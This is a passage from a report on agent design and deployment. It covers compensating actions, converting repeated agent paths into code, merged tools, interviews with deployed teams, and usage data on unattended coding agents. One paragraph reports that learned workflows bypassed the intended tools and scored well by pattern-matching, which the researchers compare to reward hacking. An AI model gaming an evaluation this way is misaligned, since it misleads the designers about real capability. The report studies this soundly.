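Only code can raise the attempt number, and only when the bank confirms that it has returned a payment. Without the attempt number, the system would also block a legitimate second payment. The record is outside the agent's state, so it survives if the harness restores the agent to an earlier point.

A compensating action makes up for one that the system can't undo. For example, the shop can send a correction after a misleading email or ask the payment company to unblock a customer. Developers can write the compensating action before giving the agent the tool that might make it necessary. If there is no good compensating action, the tool should need approval. Compensating actions take extra code and may not fully repair the harm, since a customer whose card failed at the checkout has already had a bad experience.

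The evidence for these methods comes mainly from ordinary software, not from agents.

### Turning repeated paths into code

After a few thousand runs, the shop may find that its agent always handles some exceptions the same way. If the agent sends a payout form for every returned payment, code can send the form instead.

Kumar and colleagues automated this kind of conversion. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a workflow from a set of tools. A program ran the workflow on training cases and showed the model the failures, and the model edited the code. The program kept edits that improved accuracy and discarded the rest. They compared the results with their hand-built workflows on eight tasks:

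| Workflow | Tools | Average score | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Hand-built | 0.55 | $0.49 |
| Learned | Hand-built | 0.69 | $0.37 |
| Learned | Learned | 0.76 | $0.73 |

About four fifths of the gain from 0.55 to 0.76 came from two tasks, meeting planning and trip planning, on which the learned workflows scored 1.00. On the other six, the average rose only from 0.63 to 0.68. The learned workflows' scores come from the round that did best on the evaluation cases, which inflates them somewhat.

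On three tasks, the learning methods found programs that bypassed the intended tools and made no model calls. The programs searched the input for fixed text patterns and calculated the answer, sometimes in hundreds of steps. Although most of the programs also worked on new cases, Kumar and colleagues compare this behavior to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. They leave the question of how to audit such programs to later research.

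A program without a model may be the best design for a planning puzzle with a standard format, but it would be risky for customers' messages because next month's customers may phrase things differently. A developer can at least read the program before using it, though reading hundreds of steps would take a while.

Abuzakuk and colleagues make a smaller change by merging tool calls that often occur together. Their method combines recorded runs into a graph in which each connection shows how many runs went from one state to the next. It starts a merged tool from a common connection and extends it as long as more than half of the runs continue the same way. The agent keeps its original tools, so it can still choose a different sequence of calls.

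Using merged tools cut model calls by 5.6% to 11.9% and raised the success rate by up to 4.2 percentage points, though success fell slightly in one of the four main tests. Experts had to write the rules for which states count as equivalent. In the simulated apps of AppWorld, all five merged tools logged the agent in, and agents used them in 98.2% of tasks. Logins should never have been left to the model, so the method may be most useful for finding decisions that the model shouldn't be making.

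Developers should be careful about merging calls when the result of the first sometimes changes what should happen next. For example, a merged tool that looked up an order and refunded it would skip the check for an earlier payment unless its code included that check.

Codex users can save a repeated procedure as a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and tools. Vaughan reports that the share of individual users with at least one skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026. A skill often still relies on the model to follow the instructions, so it makes the intended steps more likely without hard-coding them.

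### What deployed teams do

Many teams already limit their agents in these ways. From April to November 2025, Pan and colleagues conducted 20 detailed interviews and a survey that covered 86 systems in use or in pilot tests. Of the 60 teams that reported step counts, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had set the main sequence of steps in advance. One system that prepares medical insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works freely within each stage but can't change the order of the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without such a structure, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

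The teams said they had given up some capability in exchange for more control. Their choices are useful evidence because the teams have to deal with the failures, but they don't prove that a freer agent would have done worse. Only 39% of surveyed teams had compared their agent with a non-agent system, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal set of test cases. The sample also leaned towards the researchers' professional contacts.

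### How long agents run unattended

Newer data come mostly from coding agents, which often run for longer. The median Claude Code turn, from a user's prompt until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions up to April, found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

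People are also giving agents larger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, 25.6% of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A model made these estimates, which don't show how long the agent ran or whether it succeeded. At OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, using many agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

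In Anthropic's February data, new Claude Code users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

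Coding suits this kind of supervision because developers can test a change and discard it. Across the wider range of agents that use Anthropic's models, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but this fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Someone who steps in only when something looks wrong also has to keep watching the agent. Fortune (2026) reported in February that early users of always-on agents often still had to monitor them constantly, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences.
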